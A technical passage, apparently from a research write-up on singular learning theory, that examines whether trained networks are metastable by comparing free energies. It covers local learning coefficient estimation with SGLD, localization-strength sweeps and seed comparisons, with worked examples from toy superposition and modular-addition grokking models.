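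Both polygon moves are compatible with the hypothesis. SGD moves from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon, and this move has an antecedent because, by the formula, the 5+-gon's free energy falls below the 5-gon's at about n = 1,600. The network had only 1,000 examples, but the hypothesis requires only that a critical sample size exist, whether the actual n is above or below it. It also doesn't matter that the 6-gon has a much lower free energy than both by n = 1,600. The missing move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is not a counterexample, because the hypothesis doesn't require every Bayesian transition to appear in training.

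That makes the hypothesis too weak to diagnose a particular network. Even if it is true, an observed move between phases implies only that the posterior would favor the new phase with enough data, not that the new phase has lower free energy at the training set size n.

A counterexample would be a move that lowers the loss, the LLC and the constant together. The new phase would then have lower free energy than the old one at every n, so the two would never swap order. Moves to simpler solutions are therefore the ones to examine, such as the one-way jumps from higher to lower rank that Wang and Jacot studied. Chen and colleagues found likely antecedents for all the moves they observed except two between high-loss 4-gons. Any antecedents of those two would occur at such small n that their existence depends on the constants.

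Evidence from other systems is less direct. Elliott and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train agents to find a piece of cheese on a grid. The agents moved through distinct strategies, and their estimated LLC jumped whenever their performance suddenly improved. This fits the hypothesis, but Elliott and colleagues did not test whether the posterior switches between those strategies. They also note that changing the prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition, so whether a move has an antecedent can depend on the prior.

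Good agreement between Bayesian theory and trained networks may depend on which networks the researchers kept. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how a component of transformers emerges, and its predictions match networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD. The paper attributes the match to a training procedure that filters out runs stuck in poor minima. Someone looking for metastability would want to keep those runs.

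The size of the free energy gap is also a poor predictor of how long a network will stay in its current solution. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests the hypothesis that the logarithm of the transition time depends linearly on the change in free energy. Among 168 networks that grokked modular addition, the trend had the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions. These results are unsurprising if escape requires crossing a barrier, because the escape time in the Kramers-Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, not on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. Lakkapragada lists finding a principled way to estimate free energy barriers as an open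 problem.

### How large the errors are

For most networks, the LLC is not known from theory, so one has to estimate it by sampling near the solution. Chen and colleagues also did this for the polygons, and comparing their estimates with the true values shows how far off such estimates can be.

| Solution | True LLC | Mean estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
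| 5+-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

With one chain for the 5-gon and one for the 6-gon, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(0.85² + 0.59²) = 1.03. Multiplying this by log 1,000 = 6.9 gives about 7 nats, nearly as large as the gap of 7.4 nats that we want to measure. Averaging ten independent chains for each solution reduces the error to about 2.3 nats.

Averaging does not remove bias. All three mean estimates are too high, and the estimates for the 5+-gon and the 6-gon differ by 0.9 even though their true LLCs are the same. That difference adds an error of 6 nats to the free energy comparison at n = 1,000. Chen and colleagues also discarded some chains because they left the phase they were meant to measure.

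The uncertainty can be much larger in bigger networks. For the cheese-seeking agents, Elliott and colleagues report a mean LLC of 126 in the second phase, with a standard deviation of 47 across 25 seeds. Part of that spread may reflect real differences between the agents. But if using one agent's estimate for another put the LLC off by 47, the free energy estimate would be off by about 325 nats at n = 1,000.

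The table of polygon losses gives averages over all possible inputs, but the posterior depends on the actual training examples. A dataset of 1,000 examples contains about 167 in which the sixth feature is active, though 155 or 179 would not be unusual. The 5-gon does badly on exactly those examples, so the loss term in its comparison with the 6-gon varies between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 nats. Measuring both losses on the network's own training set removes this error. The loss difference must be measured more precisely as the number of examples, n, grows, because an error of 0.001 becomes an error of 1 nat at n = 1,000 and 1,000 nats at n = 1 million.

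The constants in the polygon table include only the prior density at each solution, and plain SGD has no explicit prior. Without that term, the gap between the 5-gon and the 6-gon would be 10.2 nats instead of 7.4. The full constant also depends on how steep the basin is, how large its flat region is and how many equivalent copies of the solution exist. Relabeling the features gives 144 copies of the 5-gon and 120 of the 6-gon, which shifts the gap by log(144/120), or 0.18 nats, toward the 5-gon. Near the critical sample size, each nat of error in the constant moves the crossing by about 55 examples.

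The curvature of the loss matters more. A direction with curvature h adds ½ log(nh/2π) to the free energy, but the formula counts only the ½ log n. At the 5+-gon, the sixth bias has a curvature of 2, and the two components of the sixth arrow have curvatures of about 0.19 each. The omitted terms add up to about −4.1 nats, which more than cancels the 3.4 nats by which the formula puts the 5+-gon's free energy above its rival's. The claim that SGD moved away from the solution with the higher posterior probability therefore rests mainly on the sampled ranking.

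Omissions of this size also make the close match between the predicted switch at 601 and the sampled switch at 600 to 700 less impressive. Chen and colleagues describe their sampler as using the stated likelihood, which includes the factor of 1/2. If it did, the correct prediction is near 1,320, about twice the observed value, and the omitted constants would have to favor the 6-gon by nearly 6 nats to account for the difference. That is plausible given the estimate for the 5+-gon. If the sampler dropped the factor too, the correct prediction is 601, which does closely match the sampled switch.

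Besides a large n, the formula requires the posterior to be concentrated near the solutions being compared. In the toy model, the posterior is too spread out below about n = 400, where many samples lie far from any known polygon. The short formula also absorbs two terms of the full expansion into its constant. The first is −(m − 1) log log n, where the multiplicity m is one more than the power of the logarithmic factor in the volume law that defines the LLC. At n = 1,000, each unit of m above 1 lowers the free energy by 1.9 nats. The second is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows but, as Levine notes, is random because it depends on the dataset.

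| Source of error | Size at n = 1,000, 5-gon against 6-gon | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| LLC noise, single chains | about 7 nats | Average more chains |
| Average loss used instead of training loss | about 5.4 nats | Use the actual training data |
| Factor of 1/2 in the loss | about 10.3 nats | Match the loss to the posterior |
| Constants beyond the prior | unknown, perhaps 6 nats | Compute curvatures, or sample both phases |

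Several of these errors could be as large as the 7.4-nat gap, so the formula alone would not settle this comparison, but the sampled posterior does. For a network without such samples, the gap should be several times the combined error before one calls the solution metastable. Large datasets often make this possible, because the loss term grows in proportion to n while most of the errors grow like log n or stay constant. With 10,000 examples, the formula favors the 6-gon by about 189 nats, and even the noise from single chains would be only 9.5 nats.

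A larger n helps less when the rivals fit equally well. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, the LLC then determines which solution the posterior favors. An LLC difference of 1 contributes 6.9 nats to the free energy difference at n = 1,000 and only 13.8 at n = 1 million. The contribution from errors in the LLC estimates grows at the same rate, so only better estimates can make the comparison more reliable. This matters when comparing memorizing and generalizing solutions, which may both fit the training data almost perfectly.

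### When no rival is known

Most people with a trained network have no list of rival solutions to compare it with. Even for the toy model, Chen and colleagues do not claim that their list of 18 families of solutions is complete. Theory rarely identifies the missing ones. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that geometric limits on how features can fit together do not predict which arrangement training produces. The arrangements also change with the loss function and correlations between features, so a list made for one setup may not apply to another.

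The formula can still narrow the search. Ignoring the constants, consider a 5-gon at n = 1,000 and an unknown rival. The rival's LLC cannot be below zero, so its complexity term can be at most 7 × 6.9 = 48 nats lower than the 5-gon's. A rival with a loss above 0.117 would fit worse by more than 48 nats, so its free energy would be higher. The LLC also cannot exceed half the number of parameters, which is 9 here, so any solution with a loss below 0.055 would have lower free energy than the 5-gon. The 6-gon has a loss of 0.048, so it meets this condition without an LLC estimate. Even with an LLC of 9, its free energy would still be 4 nats lower after adding the extra 2.75 from the prior.

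The upper limit on the LLC is far less useful in a large network. With a million parameters the limit is 500,000, and with 50,000 examples an LLC that large would raise the free energy as much as an extra loss of 108 per example. The comparison would then require measuring the rival's LLC, or at least finding a much tighter bound on it.

One could also try to detect rivals without naming them. If phases divide up the parameter space, their posterior weights add up to the total. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for free energy:

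F(total) = −log Σ exp(−F(phase))

If the trained phase had nearly all the weight, its free energy would be almost equal to the total. If the total were 5 nats lower, the trained phase would have less than 1% of the weight. The rest could belong to one strong rival or to many weak ones, since 1,000 phases with equal free energy have a combined free energy log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, lower than that of any one of them.

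The total is hard to estimate because the sampler has to reach the phases that the network has missed. The chains stuck in the 5+-gon at n = 4,000 would have missed most of the weight, without any sign that they had.

Without a trustworthy estimate of the total free energy, comparing a network's solution with its rivals cannot show that the network is at equilibrium, because an untested solution may have lower free energy. Other training runs are the obvious place to look for rivals, but runs with the same initialization and optimizer may all miss the same phase. None of Chen and colleagues' SGD runs went from a 5-gon to the 6-gon, so someone who had only the 5-gons and 5+-gons from such runs would have compared the wrong pair.

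## Estimating the local learning coefficient and varying the localization strength

Comparing the free energies of the trained solution and a competing one requires finding the competitor and estimating an LLC for each. Sampling near the trained solution can help with both. The standard way to estimate an LLC is to start a sampler at the solution, let it move around nearby and measure how far the loss rises. Sometimes the sampler leaves the area and settles somewhere with lower loss. This invalidates the estimate, but it also reveals a competing solution without any need to guess one.

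### The estimator

Let w* be the trained solution. From n training examples, Lau and colleagues estimate its LLC as

λ̂ = nβ × (mean sampled loss − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

The samples come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2)

The first term favors low loss, but less strongly than the posterior does, because β is below 1. The second term is a quadratic pull toward w*, and the localization strength γ determines how far the sampler can move from that point.

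The formula follows from the definition of the LLC as the exponent λ when the volume of parameters with excess loss below x grows like x^λ. Weighting those parameters by exp(−nβx) gives the excess loss a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. With 10,000 examples, nβ is 1,086, so an LLC of 50 means the sampled losses average 0.046 above the loss at w*. An estimate from one sample would have a standard deviation of √λ, about 7 here, so the average needs many independent samples.

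This argument works for any β as long as nβ is large. Lau and colleagues chose β = 1/log n because Watanabe proved that, at this temperature, the mean of nL matches the free energy to leading order. They only conjecture that the estimate converges to the true LLC when the quadratic pull is included, and they have not worked out which values of γ that requires.

### Running the sampler

Each SGLD step does the following:

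1. Draw a batch of m examples and compute the average gradient g of their loss.
2. Multiply g by nβ, so that the batch stands in for the whole dataset at the chosen temperature.
3. Add the pull, γ(w − w*).
4. Move against this sum by half the step size s.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance s to every parameter.

In one line, the update is

w ← w − (s/2) × [nβg + γ(w − w*)] + N(0, s)

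Lau and colleagues average the batch losses that the gradient computation already produces, so a sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step. The loss at w* should be computed on the full training set, because the estimate multiplies any error in it by nβ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the loss at w* shifts the estimate by about 72.

The step size s is the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain of samples does not spread out in the time available, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, let a = nβh + γ. The chain needs a few times 1/(sa) steps to spread out, and its variance is then 1/(1 − sa/4) times the correct value. With sa = 0.4 the variance is 11% too large, and above sa = 4 the chain diverges.

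Nobody knows all the curvatures of a large network, so Lau and colleagues borrow a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a sampler that corrects numerical errors by rejecting some of its steps. The acceptance probability for a step from w to w′ is

min(1, p(w′)q(w | w′) / [p(w)q(w′ | w)])

where p is the density being sampled and q(w′ | w) is the density of proposing w′ from w. SGLD takes every step regardless, but a low value is a sign of numerical error. They recommend an average between 0.90 and 0.95, measured on perhaps one step in twenty. Their printed instructions say to increase the step size when acceptance falls below this range. That must be a slip, since larger steps cause more numerical error, so low acceptance calls for a smaller step.

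They also recommend running the chain until the loss trace is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is far too low. They advise discarding samples from before that point, and in their own experiments they discarded the first 90% of each chain. For chains that diverge or fall to a lower loss, they suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and running longer. Larger networks need smaller steps. They used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for deep linear networks with about 1,000 parameters, and a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps for those with 100 million.

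### How accurate the samplers are

LLC estimates are tested mainly on deep linear networks because their true LLCs can be derived from theory. Lau and colleagues found good agreement between estimates and theory for networks of up to 100 million parameters, but they compared each estimate with the smallest LLC of any optimal solution, which is only a lower bound for the solution they sampled. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter benchmark by generating solutions whose individual LLCs they could calculate exactly.

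They compared plain SGLD, two versions of it that adapt the step size for each parameter as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, and two samplers with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps with γ = 1 and a million examples. The main tests used the most degenerate solutions of networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range, their estimates varied less, and they ranked solutions correctly more often. Hitchcock and Hoogland favor the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious. When its step size is too large, its loss trace spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude. But in a small transformer language model, plain SGLD could give plausible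 but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning.

The errors also depended on the solution. In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the local learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. These uneven errors are a problem for free energy comparisons because rival phases usually differ in degeneracy. If SGLD underestimates the coefficient only for the more degenerate phase, it exaggerates that phase's advantage.

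No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge on deep linear networks. The usual proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. The squared error of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even two layers violate the assumption. Far from the solution, a fixed-size step can overshoot to a point with an even larger gradient, and the next step overshoots by more. Good results on the benchmark are therefore empirical and may not carry over to other architectures. In deep linear networks, the LLC always equals half the number of directions that leave the set of optimal solutions, but in other networks it can be lower.

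### What the pull does to a quadratic loss

A quadratic loss shows exactly what the localization strength does. Suppose the loss near w* is

L(w) = L(w*) + ½ Σ hᵢxᵢ²

where xᵢ is the displacement in direction i and hᵢ is the curvature. The sampled distribution is then an independent Gaussian in each direction, with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). Direction i raises the mean loss by half its curvature times this variance. Adding up the directions and multiplying by nβ gives

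λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

The same result is the zero-slope case of a more general formula in Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*.

Each direction contributes almost ½ to the estimate if nβhᵢ is much larger than γ, and almost 0 if nβhᵢ is much smaller. The pull therefore acts as a soft threshold, and the estimate counts mainly the directions with curvature above γ/(nβ).

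Suppose a loss has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.001, and there are about 9,100 examples, so that nβ is 1,000. The true LLC is 1 because both directions are quadratic.

| γ | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 0.46 |
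| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.25 |

The estimate barely changes between γ = 10 and γ = 100, but it is only about half the true value because the localizing pull suppresses the shallow direction's contribution. Stability over a range of γ means that few directions have curvatures near the threshold for that range, so a stable estimate can still be wrong.

In a large network, the curvatures are usually spread over many orders of magnitude. If each tenfold range of curvature contained 1,000 directions, every tenfold increase in γ would lower the estimate by about 500, with no plateau. Two LLC estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same γ, n and sampler settings.

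### Chain length also limits the sampler

The formula assumes that the chain has had time to spread out. In a completely flat direction, its variance after k steps is

(1 − exp(−γsk)) / γ

If γsk is small, this is just sk, whatever the value of γ. The chain has not gone far enough to feel the pull.

This happens at published settings. For an 18-layer image classifier, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, 3,000 steps and γ = 1. The product sk is then 0.0006, so the chain moves about 0.024 in a flat direction, although the pull alone would allow about 1. Raising γ from 1 to 10 would change the variance in that direction by only 0.3%, because the chain behaves there roughly as if γ were 1/(sk), or about 1,700. A sweep from 1 to 10 would therefore produce a flat line that gives no information about the landscape. The chains would need around 15 million steps for a pull of 1 to take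 full effect.

A toy example from Cai probably shows the same effect. The loss is u²v², whose LLC is ½, and Cai varied the width of the localized region from 0.05 to 50, which corresponds to lowering γ from 400 to 0.0004. The strongest pull gave an estimate of 1.73 because Cai had centered it slightly away from the minimum. From γ = 1 down to 0.0004, the estimates stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. In these runs sk was 1, so γ = 1 is where weakening the pull should stop having much effect. However, Cai's formula for the exact value rises from 0.43 at γ = 0.25 to 0.46 at γ = 0.0004. Cai warns against treating the flat estimates as proof that the estimate does not depend on localization.

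### The sweep as a search for an exit

Varying γ can reveal more than the curvatures. A strong pull keeps the chain in its phase, while a weak one may let it leave, so the sweep also tests whether there is an exit nearby. One way to run it is as follows:

1. Finish training with full-data gradient descent, and record the loss at w*.
2. Choose the step size by the acceptance diagnostic, and keep it and the number of steps fixed.
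3. Pick values of γ about a factor of three apart, starting near 1/(sk) and going up by several orders of magnitude.
4. Run at least 20 chains with different random seeds at each value.
5. From the end of each chain, switch off the noise and the pull, and run full-data gradient descent. Do the same from w* as a control.
6. Against log γ, plot the estimates and the share of chains that end below the starting loss after this descent.

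The final descent matters because sampling noise raises the loss, which can hide an escape. If a chain moves from phase A to phase B and spreads out there, with a pull too weak to matter, the estimate becomes

λ̂ = λ_B − nβ(L_A − L_B)

In the earlier case with 3,000 examples, A has loss 0.10 and LLC 5, and B has loss 0.08 and LLC 10. Here nβ is 375, so a chain that has moved to B gives an estimate of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The chain's average loss is still above the loss at w*, so the estimate looks like a slightly low LLC for A. Descending from the end of the chain would bring the loss to 0.08 and show that the chain had moved to B.

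| Pattern as γ decreases | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate levels off and no chain leaves | Few directions have curvatures near the threshold, and the chains found no exit | Lengthen the chains, in case they never felt the weaker pull |
| The estimate rises slowly and no chain leaves | Flatter and flatter directions come into range | Confirm that the loss traces are flat |
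| The estimate falls suddenly and some chains leave | A phase with lower loss is within reach | Repeat with smaller steps |
| The estimate falls in every chain, roughly in proportion to 1/γ | The loss still slopes at w* | Compute the full-data gradient |

The slow trend is probably the normal result for a real network. Cai measured it in five small networks trained to classify handwritten digits, using an estimator based on the variance of the loss. Each doubling of the localization width divides γ by four. After 100 epochs of training, the average estimates were:

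| Width relative to typical weight size | Relative γ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 228 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 564 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 894 |

The estimate rises almost thirteenfold without leveling off. The chains moved about as far as they would under the localizing pull alone, which suggests most directions were nearly flat at these scales. Because Cai kept the step size fixed, part of the trend may come from numerical error.

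When a sudden fall occurs, the value of γ where it starts roughly indicates the distance to the competing phase. A phase at distance D from w* has a penalty of γD²/2 nats. In the toy model of superposition, the 5-gon and the nearest 6-gon are about 1.8 apart, so the penalty is about 0.15 nats at γ = 0.1 and 15 nats at γ = 10. With 5,000 examples, the 6-gon's lower loss gives it an advantage of only 12 nats at the sampler's temperature. Setting γ to 10, the top of the range that Lau and colleagues suggest, would therefore cancel the advantage that might draw a chain to the 6-gon.

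### Why an estimate can be negative

A true LLC cannot be negative, but an estimate is negative whenever the average sampled loss is lower than the loss at w*. Of the three common causes, only a real fall into another phase is evidence of metastability.

**A leftover slope.** If w* is not quite at a minimum, the chain slides downhill. Cai works out the extreme case of a purely linear loss with gradient g. The sampled distribution is a Gaussian centered at a displacement of −nβg/γ, which gives

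λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ

With nβ = 1,000 and a gradient norm of 0.01, the estimate is −100 at γ = 1 and −10 at γ = 10, even though the loss in this example has no curvature, barrier or second phase. In a real basin, the loss can fall only as far as the bottom, so the slope's contribution levels off at −nβ times the drop in loss.

Early in training, the slope of the loss dominates estimates of the local learning coefficient. In Cai's digit classifiers, the usual estimate averaged about −15,500 at initialization and −3,200 after one epoch, and became positive only between the eighth and ninth epochs. These values reflect that the loss was still descending, so checks that the network has settled have to come before the sweep over localization strengths.

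Leaving an L2 penalty out of the sampled loss has the same effect. At a minimum of L(w) + α|w|², the plain loss L still has a gradient of norm 2α|w|. With α = 0.0001 and a weight norm of 50, the gradient norm is 0.01, the same slope as in the example above. Lau and colleagues left out the penalty when they measured classifiers trained with one. For a test of metastability, the sampled loss should include every term that training minimized.

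**Numerical failure.** An inaccurate starting loss alone can make an estimate negative. Hitchcock and Hoogland's estimator computes the starting loss on a single batch of 500 examples. If the losses of individual examples had a standard deviation of 0.1, this would add an error of about 320 to an estimate with a million examples.

Large steps can also throw a chain out of its phase. Chen and colleagues report that a badly chosen step size can send a chain into a phase with lower loss, and that smaller steps help at the cost of a longer run. Batch noise adds to the problem by raising the sampler's actual temperature. If v is the variance of single-example gradients in some direction, the ratio of batch noise to the intended noise is

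s(nβ)²v / (4m)

This ratio is about 0.05v at the settings that Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks. Halving the step size halves it.

Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps, which leaves the simulated time sk unchanged, helps tell a numerical escape from a real one. If about the same share of chains still escapes, numerical errors are probably not responsible. If the escapes stop, the original ones provide little evidence about the landscape.

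Chen and colleagues show a chain in the toy model whose loss drops below that of its starting solution and stays there. For their LLC estimates, they ran ten chains per solution, each with 10,000 steps, 5,000 examples and γ = 0.1. To exclude chains like this one, they discarded any with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss, and they adjusted the step size until most chains passed. Discarding these chains is sensible when estimating an LLC, but someone testing for metastability should keep them, since they may have moved into a competing phase.

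The 5% rule can err in both directions. When losses are computed on small batches, a chain that never leaves can have many samples below the starting loss by chance. A chain that does leave can still pass the rule, as the move from A to B did above. Running gradient descent from the end of the chain avoids both errors.

A negative estimate from a real escape is stronger evidence than it may seem. Once a chain has spread out in phase B under a weak pull, its estimate is negative only if

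n(L_A − L_B) > λ_B log n

B has lower free energy than A in the actual posterior if the left side exceeds (λ_B − λ_A) log n, which is a smaller threshold. If we ignore the constants, a negative estimate therefore implies that the posterior prefers the new phase. But B can also have lower free energy when the estimate is positive. This happens in the case with 3,000 examples, where B's free energy is far lower than A's and the estimate after the move is positive.

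### An estimator that does not need the starting loss

The gamma distribution of the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², which gives another way to estimate the LLC:

λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of the sampled loss

Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019. Errors in the starting loss don't affect it, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged. It is still sensitive to slopes, and for Cai's linear loss it gives +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is the same size as the usual estimate but has the opposite sign. A reasonable-looking variance-based estimate therefore doesn't prove that the network has reached a minimum.

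Its main weakness is batch noise, which adds to the variance and gets multiplied by (nβ)². Cai corrects for this by measuring the loss on several independent batches at each sampled state. Batches at the same state differ only because of noise, so Cai estimates the noise from their spread and subtracts it. The corrected estimate is unbiased for the variance of the true loss along the chain, even if the chain has not reached equilibrium. The evaluation batches must be separate from the batches that move the chain.

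Cai tested the correction on the loss u², whose LLC is ½, using nβ = 10,000 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each loss measurement. Even after averaging 64 measurements per state, the noise raised the estimate by 6.25. Subtracting this lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Cai calculated for a sampler with the step size used.

The correction was also large in the five digit classifiers, where Cai used 512 batches of 64 examples per state. At epoch 40, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, and removing it lowered the average estimate from 801 to 180. That share varied with the localization width, from 88% at the narrowest of the four widths to 62.5% at the widest. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks while the corrected one rose. This rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of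 network and width, but it disappeared when Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss. Cai therefore treats the result as a measurement at a chosen scale, not as an estimate of the true LLC.

Computing both estimators from the same chains is a useful check for metastability. In a quadratic basin, the variance-based estimate is

½ Σ [nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)]²

which is never larger than the usual estimate and approaches it as γ falls. A variance-based estimate well above the usual one therefore suggests a slope, uncorrected noise or a chain that visited more than one phase. For example, suppose a chain with 5,000 examples spent half its time in a 5-gon and half in a 6-gon. The usual estimate would be about 1.7 and the variance-based one about 36, although the true LLCs are 7 and 8.5. The loss trace can separate the explanations, since a slope lowers the loss gradually while a change of phase usually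 produces a jump.

### How much the sweep can prove

Even a real escape is weak evidence about what training would do, because the sampler runs at a higher temperature. With n = 3,000 examples, lowering β from 1 to 1/log n reduces the effective height of a 0.01 loss barrier around phase A (nβ times the loss difference) from 30 to 3.7. The sampler may therefore quickly cross a barrier that the posterior sampler at β = 1 would almost never cross.

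The higher temperature can also hide metastability. In the same example, it makes A the preferred phase by about 22 nats, so the chains would tend to stay in A, and the sweep would fail to detect that the network is clearly metastable under the posterior.

The noise also differs, because SGLD adds equally strong noise in every direction and SGD does not. SGD may therefore leave a region by routes that SGLD rarely takes, and SGLD may leave along directions in which SGD has almost no noise.

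The chains are also short compared with training. One sampling step follows the gradient about as far as a training step with learning rate snβ/2. For the image classifier that Lau and colleagues measured, with 50,000 training examples, that learning rate is about 0.00046. All 3,000 sampling steps together follow the gradient about as far as 14 training steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but some of the training runs in that study lasted 30,000 steps at that rate. A chain that stays near its starting point at such settings is therefore almost no evidence about whether longer training would move the network.

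The number of chains also limits the conclusion. If none of 20 independent chains leaves, the probability that a chain leaves could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 100 chains, this upper bound falls to 3%, but it applies only to the chosen γ, temperature, step size and chain length.

An escape is useful mainly because it can lead to a rival solution. After gradient descent from the end of the chain, the new solution's loss can be measured, and fresh chains started there can estimate its LLC at the same γ. Using these values in the free energy comparison, with the actual n, may show that the original network is not at equilibrium under the posterior, even if SGD would never have escaped by that route on its own.

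## Comparing estimates across random seeds and training lengths

Sampling near a trained network can miss a competing solution that another training run would have found. Researchers can also train the same architecture many times from different random starting points and continue some runs for much longer. Plotting each run's final loss against its estimated LLC can show whether the runs ended in different kinds of solution.

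### Running the comparison

1. Train about 20 networks with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.
2. Continue a few of the runs to five or ten times the usual length, and save checkpoints along the way.
3. Finish a copy of each saved network with full-data gradient descent, and compute its loss on the whole training set.
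4. Tune the sampler on two or three networks. Then use the same step size, inverse temperature, localization strength, batch size and number of steps for all of them.
5. Estimate each LLC from several chains, and plot loss against LLC with one point per network. Join the checkpoints of each extended run with a line.

Keeping the sampler settings the same matters most. Cullen and colleagues sampled around one trained network, changing only the localization strength and the step size, and their estimates varied by orders of magnitude. A plot that mixes sampler settings can therefore show clusters caused by the settings rather than the networks. Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of experiments and kept those settings throughout. They occasionally got negative estimates or diverging chains, which they removed by hand. For this comparison, the negative estimates are worth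 keeping because they may indicate escapes.

It also helps to know how much of the scatter comes from the sampler. Suppose the estimates for 20 seeds have a standard deviation of 3, and each is the average of four chains whose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 4. Chain noise then contributes a standard deviation of 4/√4 = 2, so the real differences between the networks have a standard deviation of about √(3² − 2²) ≈ 2.2.

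### Reading the plot

Solutions with equal free energy lie on a straight line in this plot, because nL + λ log n is constant along it. With loss on the vertical axis, the slope is −(log n)/n. For 10,000 examples, one extra unit of LLC raises free energy as much as an extra 0.00092 of loss. If we draw this line through one cluster, any network below the line has lower free energy than that cluster, if we ignore the constants.

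| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | The runs found solutions of similar loss and complexity, which may not be the best available | Look for a rival outside these runs |
| Two clusters at equal loss | The cluster with the lower LLC has lower free energy, and the other may be metastable | Extend the runs with the higher LLC |
| Two clusters at different losses | Either cluster could have lower free energy, depending on n | Compute the free energy gap |
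| LLC still moving after the loss is flat | The network has not settled | Train until the LLC levels off too |

The larger n is, the more closely two losses must agree to count as equal. Suppose two clusters have LLCs of 40 and 60. With n = 10,000 examples, the difference in complexity is 184 nats, and a loss difference of 0.018 would cancel it. With a million examples, it is 276 nats, but a loss difference of only 0.00028 would cancel it. Two clusters that appear to have equal loss on the plot may then differ enough to reverse the ranking.

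The size of a cluster is a poor guide to its posterior weight because size depends on where the runs started and how long they lasted. Of the 500 networks that Lakkapragada trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked before training ended. Longer training might have changed that share without changing the free energy of any solution.

### Grokking in quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC through grokking in 100 networks, also trained on addition modulo 53. Each network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs. The input is a list of 106 zeros and ones, 53 for each number, and there are 53 outputs, one for each possible answer. Training used about 1,124 of the 2,809 possible sums (40%), with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weak L2 penalty.

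Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once and stayed there, while test accuracy stayed low for a long time. The average LLC rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved. After test accuracy leveled off, the LLC kept falling for a while before it reached a plateau. Anyone who relied on the accuracy curves would have concluded that these networks had settled while they were still changing.

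Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It rose and fell with the LLC during grokking, but near the end it began to rise while the LLC continued to fall. The two can diverge because the LLC depends mainly on how many directions are curved, and the trace on how strongly they curve. A basin with 100 directions of curvature 1 has a trace of 100 and an LLC of 50. If half of those directions go flat and the rest sharpen to a curvature of 3, the trace rises to 150 while the LLC falls to 25. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty similarly simplified their networks' solution while sharpening the directions that remained curved. From the trace alone, the networks would have appeared to be moving to a less favorable solution.

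If the estimates rank the solutions correctly, the memorizing networks were not at equilibrium under the posterior. With 1,124 examples, one unit of LLC adds as much to the free energy as about 0.006 of loss, and the training loss was already close to zero, so the later solutions had lower free energy. The estimates don't show whether a barrier or slow relaxation caused the delay.

The published curves are averages over 100 seeds. If each network's LLC dropped suddenly but at a different time, the average would still decline smoothly. Plotting each run separately, shifted so that its test accuracy passes 50% at time zero, would distinguish sudden drops from gradual drift.

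### Checking the ranking against the formulas

Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the LLC as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one, but their formulas give the memorizing solution the lower LLC.

The LLC bounds for the memorizing solution assume that the first layer stays frozen at its random initial values and only the output weights fit the data. With modulus p and K hidden neurons, there are pK output weights, so the LLC is at most pK/2, which is 27,136 here. The lower bound is p(2p − 1)/2, or about 2,783.

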